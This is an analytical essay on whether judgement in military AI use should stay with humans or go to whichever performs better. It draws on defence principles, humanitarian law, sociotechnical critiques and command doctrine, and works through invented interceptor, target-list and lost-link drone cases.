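# Anthropocentric and technocentric framings of responsible AI in defence: should military judgement stay with humans?

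## Military AI and what armed forces mean by using it responsibly

Military AI is software that armed forces use for tasks that would normally need human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in an aerial photograph or predicting when an engine will fail. Many armed forces have promised to use it responsibly, but they do not all mean the same thing by that. In the anthropocentric framing, humans must continue to make and answer for the important judgements in war, with AI as their instrument. In the technocentric framing, responsible use depends mainly on the system's measured performance and assurance, and tasks should go to whichever does them better, human or machine.

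### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Much military AI is used away from the battlefield. *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report by GC REAIM, an international commission that the Dutch government launched in 2023, lists a British tool that checks recruits' medical records and French software that tracks equipment in warehouses. The US Department of Defense had 378 recorded uses of AI in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by GAO, Congress's audit office. The argument about military judgement concerns the smaller group of systems that affect the use of force.

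Some of these are decision-support systems, which analyse data and offer information, predictions or recommendations to a person who formally decides. GC REAIM sorts their functions into describing a situation, predicting how it will develop and prescribing what to do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) points out that armed forces have had such tools since the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that experts wrote by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from large volumes of data.

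An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. This definition closely follows the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and does not mention AI. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, gives the example of the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, which defend ships against incoming missiles. They fit the American definition and need only conventional programming. More than 40 states have fielded guns of this type since the 1980s. Other definitions would cover a different set of weapons. Schraagen cites a 2022 review that found twelve definitions among states and major international bodies, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, still describes a field in which nobody can agree on what the term means.

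Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons go wrong in different ways, so an objection to one may not apply to the other. With decision support, a person makes the decision, but the software may shape it so heavily that the person adds little. With an autonomous weapon, no person makes the final selection, and Wood and colleagues think the main worries about the more constrained weapons are reliability and mistakes.

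Some drones can be remotely piloted at the start of a flight and close to autonomous at the end. Ukrainian firms sell "last mile" modules for drones that a pilot normally steers by radio. If jamming cuts the link, the module carries the attack through to the target by itself.

### From finding a target to assessing the strike

US doctrine divides an attack on a target that turns up at short notice into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Other armed forces use different names for much the same work, and AI can be used at every step.

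Finding means picking out a possible target from a mass of images, intercepted calls and radar returns. AI is best suited to this task. Maven, a Pentagon project that began in 2017, detects and identifies objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity. The company Primer markets software that isolates Russian speech in intercepted audio, translates it and summarises it. Some systems also nominate targets. Israel's Lavender gives individuals a risk score based on signs such as phone metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address, and ranks them for possible attack. A companion system, Gospel, does similar work for buildings and infrastructure. Israel maintains that a human must approve any lethal action. As Wood and colleagues note, public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, so details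 of how people used it deserve some caution.

Fixing means confirming what the object is and exactly where it is. GC REAIM reports that Ukrainian drones with AI identify and locate enemy positions in real time, even where satellite navigation does not work. Tracking means following the target as it moves. Computer-vision software can follow a vehicle from frame to frame, which an analyst would otherwise have to do by watching a screen.

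In the fourth step, also named "target", somebody chooses a weapon, estimates the risk to civilians and decides whether to attack. Software can support each of these tasks. The Singapore Armed Forces are testing and gradually fielding a command system that matches weapons to targets and proposes strike options.

Engaging is the attack itself, the step that autonomous weapons take over. In an emergency, South Korea's Cheongeom anti-tank missile can lock on to a fixed target without its operator, using an algorithm trained on more than 800,000 images. Wood and colleagues calculate that this many frames would make between 3.7 and 9.25 hours of film, depending on the frame rate, and doubt that this is enough for a weapon meant to destroy vehicles and probably kill the people in them. The comparison is a little unfair, since well-chosen stills vary far more than consecutive frames of a film. But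 a large number of training images is weak evidence of how a missile will behave on a smoky battlefield against an enemy trying to fool it.

Assessing means finding out whether the attack destroyed the target and whom else it harmed, then deciding whether to strike again. Software can compare images from before and after the attack. A mistake here directly affects the next round of targeting, because a tank that the software wrongly records as destroyed drops off the target list, and forces may strike a destroyed tank again if the software records it as intact.

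A decision to use force is spread out over time and over many people. Schraagen, citing the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, points out that people exercise several forms of control before anyone activates a weapon. Human judgement can therefore enter long before that point, in the planning and the choice of limits. But by the time a commander looks at a proposed strike, software may also have determined which objects the commander sees, what label each one carries and which options are available.

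### In, on and out of the loop

The usual shorthand for the human's role comes from control engineering. A human is "in the loop" if the system cannot attack until they approve, and "on the loop" if the system attacks by itself while they watch and can stop it. A human is "out of the loop" if the system attacks and nobody can intervene.

These terms describe a person's role in releasing a weapon, and we can infer very little from them about how good the person's judgement is. An analyst who approved each name on a list after a two-second glance would be in the loop. A naval officer might spend an hour working out which sectors of sky a Phalanx gun can safely cover, given the airliners nearby, and then switch it to automatic. The officer is on the loop at best, but has surely exercised more judgement than the analyst.

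The labels do not specify whether the person has time, independent information, some grasp of how the system fails, and the standing to say no. Without these, the person can fall into automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence directive to its own staff and project teams, addresses part of this problem. It states that a team whose software gives "advice" to an operator should identify what other sources of information there are, to learn how much the AI influences the decision. Diplomats have tried to describe what the labels omit with the phrase "meaningful human control", which has no agreed definition.

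### What the judgement has to cover

The law defines much of what a person or a machine must get right in an attack. International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, has three rules that come up throughout the debate. They appear in their fullest form in Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Attackers must also spare soldiers who have surrendered or whose wounds have put them out of action, so recognising a uniform or a rifle is not enough to establish that a person may be attacked.

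Proportionality prohibits an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The rule includes no formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains. Compliance depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a breach.

Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm. They must also call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

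The first rule looks, at least in easy cases, like a classification problem, which one can test a machine on, but the second looks much less like one. States and lawyers dispute whether the rules require a human to make these assessments or only require the attacker to get them right. The British ministry also reviews the legality of every new weapon, including AI-enabled weapons, before it enters service, as part of the Article 36 process under the Protocol.

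### "Responsible AI" as a policy term

Defence ministries have supplemented the law with principles specific to AI, starting with the United States. The Defense Innovation Board, an outside advisory committee, began work in July 2018 and spent 15 months on public consultations, expert roundtables, a classified "red team" session and a tabletop exercise (Stanley-Lockman, 2021, *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*). The Pentagon adopted five principles in February 2020, which its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center set out in *A Closer Look*. NATO agreed on six in 2021. The UK Ministry of Defence published five in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), after consulting over 100 experts for more than 18 months.

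The lists are very similar. Each includes principles that mainly bind people, principles that mainly describe the system, and several that do both.

| | US (2020) | NATO (2021) | UK (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly demands on people | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Human-centricity; responsibility |
| Mainly demands on systems | Reliable; governable | Reliability; governability | Reliability |
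| Both | Equitable; traceable | Lawfulness; explainability and traceability; bias mitigation | Understanding; bias and harm mitigation |

The American version of "responsible" requires staff to exercise appropriate judgement and care and to remain responsible for the development, deployment and use of AI. "Reliable" applies to the system, which must have well-defined uses and which the department must test for safety, security and effectiveness within those uses for as long as it is in service. Traceability applies to both the system and the people, because it requires methods and data that an auditor can inspect and personnel who understand the technology.

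Small differences in wording between the American and British principles matter. The Innovation Board had proposed that humans remain responsible for the "outcomes" of AI systems as well as for their use, as ANSI (2019), the American standards body, reported. The text the Pentagon adopted omits that word, while the British principle requires accountability for outcomes. An officer who followed the rules in using a well-tested system, but whose strike killed civilians anyway, would be in a rather different position under the two texts.

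"Human-centricity" is also easy to misread. A year before the British list appeared, Stanley-Lockman compared allied approaches and found a common idea that machines should not replace humans and that humans stay accountable for decisions. The British principle of human-centricity instead concerns the effects of AI on everyone it touches, including civilians and the targets of attack. The UK Ministry of Defence adds that there may be a strong ethical case for an AI system that leads to a more ethical outcome, so someone with technocentric views could readily accept the principle.

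Ministries wrote these lists partly to encourage the use of AI. GAO describes the Pentagon's responsible AI as a way to ensure safety and trustworthiness with the goal of speeding up adoption, and the British ministry wanted an approach that would "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. The American emphasis has since moved further in that direction. A January 2026 strategy has a section on "responsible AI" under the motto "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", Defense One (2026) reported, and it requires contracts for AI services to permit "any lawful use". Officials told the congressional auditors that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). NATO restated its six principles in 2024, and Britain's five remain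 the basis of its policy. However, many of the tools needed to support the British principles do not exist yet, according to the 2024 directive that makes them binding on staff.

Most of the time the two kinds of demand support each other. Commanders can hardly take responsibility for a system that behaves unpredictably, and they learn what to expect from it through testing. The demands conflict when human involvement makes the system perform worse. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that constant real-time supervision may be "an unnecessary and inappropriate constraint on operational performance". It gives the example of a ship under attack by hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to fire faster than a person can react. The ministry proposes that people exercise control earlier, by setting the limits within which the system operates.

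That seems right for a ship at sea, where almost anything approaching at such a speed is a missile. It is harder to apply in a town, where what a man with a phone does in the next minute may determine whether he is a lawful target. The same British document treats the ability to exercise human judgement over outcomes as essential, but also accepts that not using AI might sometimes be unethical. None of the three lists ranks its principles, so they don't settle whether humans should keep reviewing a system's choices if careful tests showed that it struck the wrong people less often without that review.

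## The two framings defined, and the objection that they divide human from machine too sharply

Someone who says that military judgement should stay with humans may want a person to make the decision, or only to answer for it afterwards. They may think reviewers should judge a decision by how the person reasoned, or that armed forces should respond to mistakes mainly by changing how people work. The two framings differ on each of these points, but people often combine answers from both.

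### Four questions

| Question | Anthropocentric answer | Technocentric answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A person with real power to refuse | Whichever does the task better, person or machine |
| Who answers for the outcome? | The person who made or adopted the judgement | Mainly those who built, tested, approved and fielded the system |
| By what standard do we judge a decision? | Whether the person understood the situation and weighed it properly | How often such decisions turn out right, compared with the alternative |
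| What do we fix after a mistake? | Training, time, staffing and authority | Software, data, tests and limits on use |

The locus of judgement is the person or machine in a military organisation that settles a decision. A machine "decides" only in the sense that its output determines what happens without further choice by a person. The Australian Army Research Centre distinguishes decision support from decision delegation, in which a system carries out actions once somebody has authorised it. A commander who delegates still makes a decision, but may not choose which vehicle a missile hits.

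Nobody thinks a machine can stand trial, so the dispute is over which people are accountable, and for what. On the anthropocentric view, a commander is accountable for each specific attack. On the technocentric view, the heaviest duties fall earlier, on the engineers and officials who vouched for the system, and the commander is accountable mainly for keeping it within its tested limits.

The two standards of judgement can lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose an officer classifies 100 vehicles after careful thought and gets 90 right, while a program gets 95 right. Under a technocentric standard, five errors are better than ten, and little else matters. Under an anthropocentric standard, we would want to know whether the officer had good grounds for each of the ten wrong classifications, and we would also object to an officer who got all 100 right by guessing.

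After a strike on the wrong house, investigators could find that the staff were exhausted and had nobody to consult, or that the training images included too few houses of that kind. Both could easily be true. The framings differ on where investigators should look first and whether a better classifier would be a sufficient remedy.

### Who uses the labels

A few people do use the term "anthropocentric". Koch and Matter (2024), in *Who Decides What to Do?*, emphasise the anthropocentric nature of responsible system design. They hold that responsibility belongs only to humans with the capacity for freedom, not to machines. Wolfgang Koch is chief scientist at Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute that works on the Future Combat Air System, a European project to combine a crewed fighter jet with drones.

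Koch (2022) gives the argument in more detail in *Elements of an Ethical AI Demonstrator for Responsibly Designing Defence Systems*. To be responsible is literally to be obliged to respond, as one responds to a judge, and only someone who acts freely can do that. Responsibility also connects persons, because a person bears it for other persons and must justify themselves to a personal authority. Koch concludes that responsible systems design is "by definition 'anthropocentric'".

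This argument is about who is responsible, and it does not imply that a person must make every decision. In the same paper, Koch accepts that fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft "may well be justifiable, even necessary in certain situations", provided that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible. In a 2021 essay for the Heinrich Böll Foundation, Koch had called it misleading for official documents to demand that an operator be able to intervene "at all times".

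Koch uses "anthropocentric" to describe a duty of engineers, but Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights, uses it to criticise an assumption that lawyers make. The Geneva Graduate Institute's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) summarises Greipl's doctoral thesis on the kind of decision-maker assumed in IHL. Greipl calls this figure "the Human", describes the conception behind it as "humanistic and anthropocentric", and argues that this conception cannot account for how armed forces now make decisions.

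Almost nobody claims the technocentric label, and people with technocentric views tend to talk about reliability, precision or assurance instead. Ansgar Rieks, a retired general who was deputy chief of the German Air Force until 2023, comes close to claiming it in *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, an interview with him and Koch in *Ethics and Armed Forces*. Rieks wonders whether a measurable algorithm that many experts helped to write might be better than leaving responsibility to "a sometimes volatile single person". He also cites the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, in southern Germany. Their anti-collision systems would have prevented it if a controller under enormous pressure had not intervened. Since then, he says, aviation has relied on the technology and, in case of doubt, put people second.

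But Rieks also says that it would be disastrous for a soldier to surrender responsibility to anyone, and wants a human always to be able to override the machine. Rieks is therefore technocentric about whose judgement is more reliable but anthropocentric about who is responsible. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) also mixes the two framings. It treats accountability as a moral and legal condition that only a human can meet, but points out that human decisions under stress have always been opaque and that AI systems may leave a better record of the information behind a decision.

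Koch's position is mixed on the standard of judgement too. Koch thinks engineers can turn many of the simpler rules of engagement into thresholds, so that a weapon could not attack automatically unless the probability that its target is a combatant exceeds a set figure. But Koch recognises that such a figure might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. Koch also sees no technical solution at present for proportionality, which requires weighing one value against another. The two labels are therefore more accurate when applied to a person's answer to a single question than to the person as a whole.

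### Interface design, anthropomorphism and optimism

Human-centred interface design means building screens and controls that suit the people who use them. Koch's Ethical AI Demonstrator, a training system for air-force staff, is an example. When the software marks a vehicle as hostile, the user can enlarge the image, see which features the algorithm relied on, find out which sensor was decisive and check the rules of engagement. An engineer with technocentric views would build the same screen if trials showed that it reduced mistakes, and drop it if they didn't. Someone with anthropocentric views might keep it even without any gain in accuracy, because an officer cannot take responsibility for a decision they had no means of examining.

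Anthropomorphism is describing machines as if they had minds. In the Lieber Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Humans in Military Decision-Making* (2024), Greipl lists "learning", "memory" and "autonomy" among the words that encourage it, and objects to lawyers who write that a weapon can "comply with" IHL. Greipl's best example is "prediction". Whether someone is a lawful target depends on their own status or present conduct, but a predictive system draws on data about how other people behaved in the past, so an officer who reads its output as a judgement about that person has misunderstood it.

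Anthropocentrism and anthropomorphism sound alike but often conflict. Koch insists that a machine is always "something" and never "somebody", and suggests reading "AI" as "artificial instinct", a phrase from the novelist Stanisław Lem. Philosophers also use "anthropocentric" for the view that only humans have a special dignity. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics*, in *Ethics and Armed Forces*, describes critics of that view who point to the abilities of animals. Someone could agree with those critics and still want a human to approve air strikes.

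The technocentric framing is a way of deciding what counts as responsible, so it differs from general optimism about technology, which is a forecast. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, describes a panel at a 2024 AI exposition in Washington whose members expected AI weapons to make future wars incredibly lethal but also precise and humane. An assurance engineer applying the technocentric framing would want to see the test results first, and might well reject most of the products on show.

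One of the best-known arguments against autonomous weapons relies largely on performance. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked for 20 years as a researcher at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, made it in 2016 at a meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the main diplomatic forum on the subject. She restates it in a chapter of Bächle and Bareis's *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). Suchman argues that telling civilians from combatants takes an awareness of the situation that nobody has managed to write as code, and that IHL is little help to programmers because it defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. She concluded that lethal autonomous weapons violate IHL and that states should prohibit them.

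Suchman also borrows a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, in the dispute over American plans for missile defence. Tests can show that software meets its specification, but not that the specification suits the conditions in which people will use the software. To establish that, engineers need repeated trials in near-real conditions or experience of actual use, and Suchman thinks neither is possible with complex weapons whose errors kill people.

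Machine perception has improved greatly since 2016, so Suchman's claim about what machines cannot recognise needs retesting. Parnas's point holds up better, because an enemy will look for the conditions that the testers left out.

### Three invented cases

Suppose the crew of a missile interceptor guarding an air base have eight seconds to stop an incoming missile after detecting it. They can set the interceptor to fire automatically or to wait for an operator's consent. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, notes that operators of some existing air defences have only seconds to authorise fire, and argues that this leaves them no time to assess the target critically. Requiring consent would therefore add very little human judgement here, so the anthropocentric case for it is weak.

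The important human decision comes before launch, as it does with the ship defences that the UK Ministry of Defence describes. Koch remarks that a frigate's commander would not switch on its automatic missile defences on arriving in Kiel during the city's annual sailing festival. If "who decides" refers only to the moment of launch, hardly anyone who wants missile defences could take an anthropocentric view of them. The definition works only if it includes the decision to switch the system on. Even Suchman's 2016 argument concerned human targets and set aside defences that respond to an unambiguous signal from an incoming uncrewed device.

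The two framings would lead to different investigations if the interceptor shot down a friendly jet. Investigators with anthropocentric views would start with the commander and ask why the automatic mode was on while aircraft were returning to base. Those with technocentric views would start with the rates at which friendly aircraft are hit. If the automatic mode hits one friendly aircraft in a thousand engagements and crews who must consent hit three, these investigators would keep the automatic mode and improve how it identifies aircraft.

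In the second case, an analyst receives a ranked list of 40 buildings that software has nominated as targets, and has 90 minutes to approve or reject them. That leaves a little over two minutes for each. Formally the analyst decides everything. Suchman reproduces a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey that helps to show what may really be happening. Sharkey distinguishes five levels of control:

1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
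2. The program suggests alternatives and a person chooses among them.
3. The program selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. The program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. The program selects and attacks without any human involvement.

In Sharkey's analysis, only level 1, and possibly level 2, leaves humans enough control. The analyst's list would look the same on screen at level 2 or level 3. Which level it is depends on whether the analyst has the time and standing to reject the top entry and look for something better.

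The analyst and the software may also make the same mistakes. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Greipl considers software that identifies threats by how people walk or behave. It may flag a disabled civilian whose gait was missing from the training data. If the analyst also finds the gait suspicious, the error goes unnoticed. Even if we knew exactly how accurate each is alone, we might still not know how often the two together would approve an attack on a civilian.

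The analyst signs anyway. Bode uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a person who takes the blame for a process they had little power over. The arrangement is anthropocentric about who is held responsible but nearly technocentric about who decides. The ministry probably never chose that combination or tested whether the software was fit for such a large role in the decision.

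For the third case, suppose a drone operator has picked out an army truck, and jamming cuts the radio link 40 seconds before impact. The drone could carry on, circle or fly home. If it carries on, a human has still chosen the target, but nobody can call off the attack if a bus pulls up beside the truck. Suppose instead that the operator sent the drone to find any armoured vehicle within a five-kilometre square and lost contact before it found one. Then no human chose the vehicle. A rule that only required "a human in the loop" at launch would treat the two attacks alike.

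Suchman discusses a similar scenario from Melissa Flagg, then a senior Pentagon research official. Flagg imagined a thoroughly tested robot that has its mission and its weapon but has lost communications, and asked whether it should then decide by itself to fire. Suchman replies that real fighting lacks the clarity the scenario assumes. Rieks sees unreliable communication links as a reason to keep a pilot in a crewed aircraft among the drones.

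Someone with technocentric views would compare the lost-link rules in trials and choose the one with the best results. Someone with anthropocentric views would say that the rule is itself a judgement, which a named person must make before launch and defend afterwards. These answers conflict only if the trials favour carrying on and the commander thinks the chance to call off an attack is worth some loss of accuracy.

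### The sociotechnical objection

In each case, who decided depended heavily on the circumstances around the person and the machine, such as the time available, the orders and the reliability of a radio. Greipl, Bode and Suchman conclude that both framings start by dividing human from machine too sharply. On their sociotechnical view, people and AI systems shape each other's decisions, so we should judge the whole arrangement.

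Greipl's 2024 article begins with a question Greipl often hears, whether AI might comply with IHL better than humans. Those who answer yes and those who answer no both treat human and machine as rivals and expect the machine to meet a standard written for humans. Greipl objects that many failures cannot be attributed to the human or the machine alone, because they depend on the task, the surroundings, how long a system has been in use and how well its users can question it.

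Greipl's main illustration is bias. Engineers cannot remove it and leave a neutral machine, because people choose the data, build the system and interpret its output. Greipl expects biases to persist in AI systems for as long as they persist in society, and would rather ask how human decision-makers, working with AI, can best uphold the law. That question leads to different remedies. An expert report that Greipl contributed to suggests confining decision-support systems to certain tasks, constraining systems that continue to learn in use, and slowing the process where people must make legal assessments.

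In the 2025 article, Greipl takes the criticism further, saying that experts in IHL imagine an ideal decision-maker who is rational, free of emotion and bias, and in control of their tools. This ideal is a problem for anyone who wants humans to keep the decision. If good judgement is neutral calculation, then a machine advertised by its makers as a neutral calculator will look like the better candidate, and the human like a source of error. The anthropocentric framing would then provide the main premise of the technocentric argument.

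That is a good argument against defending human judgement on the grounds that humans calculate better. It doesn't work against people who value human judgement for mercy or conscience.

Bode argues that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, arises from the interaction between people and machines, so we cannot understand it by studying each separately. Bode calls this "distributed agency". The argument is a criticism of engineers' habit, since at least the 1970s, of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at" and then dividing up the work. A 2018 concept note from the UK Ministry of Defence uses the same logic. Drawing on critics within engineering, Bode replies that these strengths and weaknesses change when work is reassigned. If a machine takes over a task because people are slow at it, someone must then watch the machine, and people are poor at watching for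 rare failures.

Bode proposes a spectrum of practices, with more room for human agency at one end and more for machine agency at the other. A practice is the way a particular group of people works with a particular system, so the same software could occupy different places on the spectrum in two headquarters. Armed forces could plot their practices, see which direction they are moving in and decide where that is acceptable. Bode suggests that a shift towards machine agency may matter less in processing data than in nominating targets. Practices would be difficult to plot because modern headquarters connect many people and systems at once, and small shifts at each connection could add up.

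Suchman reaches a similar position from the word "autonomy", arguing that it is a capacity of particular configurations of people and technologies, never of a person or a device alone. A 2024 interview with Suchman, *There Is No Such Thing as a Machine That Acts*, takes its title from the idea that machines act only in relation to people. Suchman also includes far more people in the relevant configuration than Greipl or Bode. In Suchman's view, the humans who ought to have meaningful control include the citizens in whose name a state fights, and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which went ahead despite worldwide protest, shows that control missing. This point is important for democracy, but it gives a ministry little help with the analyst's list, because a country could have excellent public control over whether it goes to war and still field a terrible targeting system.

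Other recent work broadly shares this view. Hälterlein and Weber's *"Meaningful Human Control" and Complex Human-Machine Assemblages* rejects both the promise of fast, precise machines and the critics' belief that human control can keep people independent of them. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?* (2025) describes decision-support systems as active participants in a "decision ecology" rather than passive tools. *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), an Amsterdam doctoral thesis, reverses the usual legal question and examines how machine learning shapes the assessments that targeting law requires.

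The objection is most convincing about the analyst, where separate scores for human and software would mislead. But a ministry must still choose between an analyst with the list, an analyst without it and an analyst with the list and twice the time, and it needs some standard for comparing them. Someone with technocentric views could accept nearly everything in Greipl's 2024 article and test whole arrangements instead of components. Comparison does not require anthropomorphism either, since we can compare the accident records of pilots and autopilots without supposing that an autopilot has a mind.

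Much of the anthropocentric framing also survives the objection. Bode calls a human-centric approach to design and use "critical", provided that people remain able to exercise their agency. Greipl wants AI to assist humans rather than displace them, for instance by helping them manage their emotions under extreme stress. Neither suggests that a machine should be held accountable for an attack. The main change their work implies is that we should apply the four questions to the whole arrangement.

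### Whether shared agency lets people escape blame

If agency belongs to the whole arrangement, a colonel facing an inquiry can say that the software ranked the building, the analyst approved it, a contractor chose the data, and the colonel was only one part of a network. Some sociotechnical writing seems to invite this excuse. Kropp and Renner argue in *Automation, Co-Agency and Responsibility*, which concerns healthcare, that responsibility "cannot be attributed to discrete actors", whether human or digital, and that it emerges from the relations between them. A military court could do very little with that view, and the result might be a responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

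The reply is that explaining how a decision came about is different from settling who must answer for it. For Suchman, the key question is what room a given configuration leaves for human responsibility and accountability. Bode accepts that international law must be addressed to humans, and points to legal scholars who would share responsibility among the people who design and use a system. On this account, the present habit of looking for one human in the loop lets everyone who set up the job escape responsibility, because the analyst in the crumple zone takes the blame. Hälterlein and Weber add in *Ethics and Armed Forces* that calling a weapon "autonomous" hides the decisions of the people who designed it.

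Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, gives philosophical support for the reply. Many ethicists worry about responsibility gaps because they picture the machine as acting independently. Nyholm thinks it is more accurate to say that humans and machines collaborate, with humans starting, supervising and managing what the machine does. If so, there are usually people to hold responsible.

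Aviation offers a partial model. Rieks recalls accidents in which a technical defect coincided with an operational failure, which made it extremely difficult to assign responsibility to a single point. The industry responded by making critical parts extremely reliable and insuring the remaining risk. That works tolerably well for passengers, who chose to board and whose families receive compensation. People who live near a target made no such choice, and they would not learn from a payment whether anyone had done wrong.

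The reply succeeds for Bode and Suchman, who still attend to human accountability, but not for the stronger claim of Kropp and Renner, at least if armed forces adopted it. It also depends on somebody assigning the duties in advance. In the analyst's case, one officer would have to answer for allowing only 90 minutes, an official for accepting the software's error rate, and the analyst for the checks possible in two minutes. Investigators could then hold more people to account than they can now. If a ministry adopts the language of distributed agency but never writes down those duties, the colonel's excuse will probably work.

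## Command doctrine and the delegation of judgement to machines

Under military doctrine, the official guidance on how to lead and fight, commanders are responsible for everything their forces do, so they cannot shift the blame to a network. But they are also meant to let other people make decisions out of their sight. Supporters of human judgement rely on the commander's responsibility, while some researchers see this kind of delegation as a model for directing machines.

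### Command, control and judgement

The Australian Defence Force's *Command* (2024) covers both ideas in detail. It defines command as the authority that a commander lawfully exercises over subordinates by virtue of rank or assignment. It divides command into five elements: three that a commander has (responsibility, authority and accountability) and two that a commander does (making decisions and leading). Responsibility is the expectation that someone will do their duty properly, authority is the right and power to do it, and accountability is answering for the result. *Command* questions whether responsibility can exist without the other two.

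Commanders are accountable even for failures they neither knew about nor caused. The doctrine cites the example of General Joseph Votel, who headed US Central Command when a 2017 raid in Yemen killed an American serviceman and between four and twelve civilians. Votel told a Senate committee that he accepted responsibility for all of it. Under Australian law, however, commanders are criminally responsible for a subordinate's war crime only if they knew of it or were reckless about it, and failed to take reasonable measures.

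Control is narrower than command. It is a commander's authority over part of what other organisations do, and in practice it means giving direction, collecting feedback and comparing progress with the plan. The Australians call control "more of a science than an art", because much of it concerns measurable things such as fuel, distance and weapon range. Software fits easily into that work, whereas command "depends on actions only human beings can perform".

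That claim is plainly anthropocentric, and the doctrine contains surprisingly little argument for it. On the Australian account, judgement rests on experience, expertise and intuition, and people use it to turn general knowledge into an understanding of a particular situation. Commanders then decide either analytically, by comparing several options against set criteria, or intuitively, by recognising a familiar pattern and taking the first solution that will work. But planning software also compares options, and machine learning is largely pattern recognition. The Australians also warn that after 96 hours without sleep, no amount of training will preserve a commander's ability to tell friend from foe.

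The doctrine's better reasons for reserving judgement for humans come from the relationship it describes between commanders and subordinates. If judgement were only a skill at reaching good decisions, the doctrine would give us little reason to keep it with humans.

### Mission command and commander's intent

One Australian account places styles of command on a spectrum. In prescriptive command, at one end, the commander tries to reduce uncertainty by processing a lot of information, issues detailed orders and expects strict compliance. In mission command, at the other end, commanders state their intent and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Mission command goes back to the Prussian army, which called it *Auftragstaktik*, and NATO has adopted it as its overall philosophy of command.

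Commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose, broad method and intended outcome. Suppose a company has been ordered to hold a bridge without being told why, and the enemy is about to capture it. Blowing up the bridge might be right if the purpose was to keep the enemy on the far bank, but it would be a disaster if friendly tanks needed to cross the next day.

Subordinates have a duty to use their initiative when orders no longer fit, and the Australians think that neglecting an opportunity deserves harsher criticism than an honest error of judgement. Their freedom has limits, including the law of armed conflict and the commander's own checks. Commanders also mix the two styles. In 1918 Lieutenant General John Monash wanted tanks to lead the attack on the French village of Hamel, but deferred to subordinates who preferred to lead with infantry behind a moving artillery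 barrage. Once the fighting began, Monash insisted that everyone stick to the plan, and the corps took its objectives in 93 minutes.

### The doctrinal argument for human judgement

These ideas suggest an argument, although the Australian doctrine does not set it out in this form:

1. War is uncertain, and an enemy is working to make it more so, so any order may stop fitting the situation.
2. Someone close to the events must then interpret the order in the light of its purpose.
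3. Commanders can leave that interpretation to others only where there is mutual trust, and where those others will answer for what they do.
4. Machines can neither trust anyone nor answer for anything.
5. So the interpretation must stay with humans.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but it also supports delegating judgement to machines. The Australian military tells commanders to assume that the enemy will disrupt their communications, and a drone that needs constant instructions is useless once that happens.

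The second premise is strongest under mission command and matters less under prescriptive command, which the Australians think appropriate for offensive cyber operations and for tense periods when a miscalculation could be disastrous.

On the third premise, trust is less of an obstacle than it looks. The Australians describe it as confidence in each person's reliability and competence, and tests could give a commander that confidence in a machine. Subordinates must also trust their commander, because they will take the initiative only if they believe that the commander will stand by them after an honest mistake. A machine does not need that reassurance, so its inability to trust may matter very little. A much harder problem is that it cannot answer for its actions.

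*The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, accepts the conclusion for attacks on people. It argues that only humans can bear command responsibility, and treats human control "at the point of lethal effect" as non-negotiable. But it distinguishes such attacks from automatic defences that fire at incoming missiles. It also approves of how Australian artillery units let a computer generate firing data, then verify the result by hand against maps and safety traces before they fire. This works because a person can check the computer's answer independently, which is not possible with some newer systems.

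### Compliance, judgement and advice nobody can follow

Lukas Filler's main concern in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* is that officers will confuse compliance with judgement. A system is reliable if it performs to its specification, and an officer complies by using it as the rules allow. Filler imagines an algorithm trained in cities that correctly flags certain behaviour there as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour may be ordinary civilian life. If a unit uses the algorithm there and attacks the people it flags, the machine has worked as designed. Filler blames the human who relied on its certificate without considering the new surroundings.

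The computer scientist David Parnas made much the same point about missile-defence software. Filler concludes from it that commanders who cannot explain when and why a system is reliable have not earned the authority to delegate lethal action to it.

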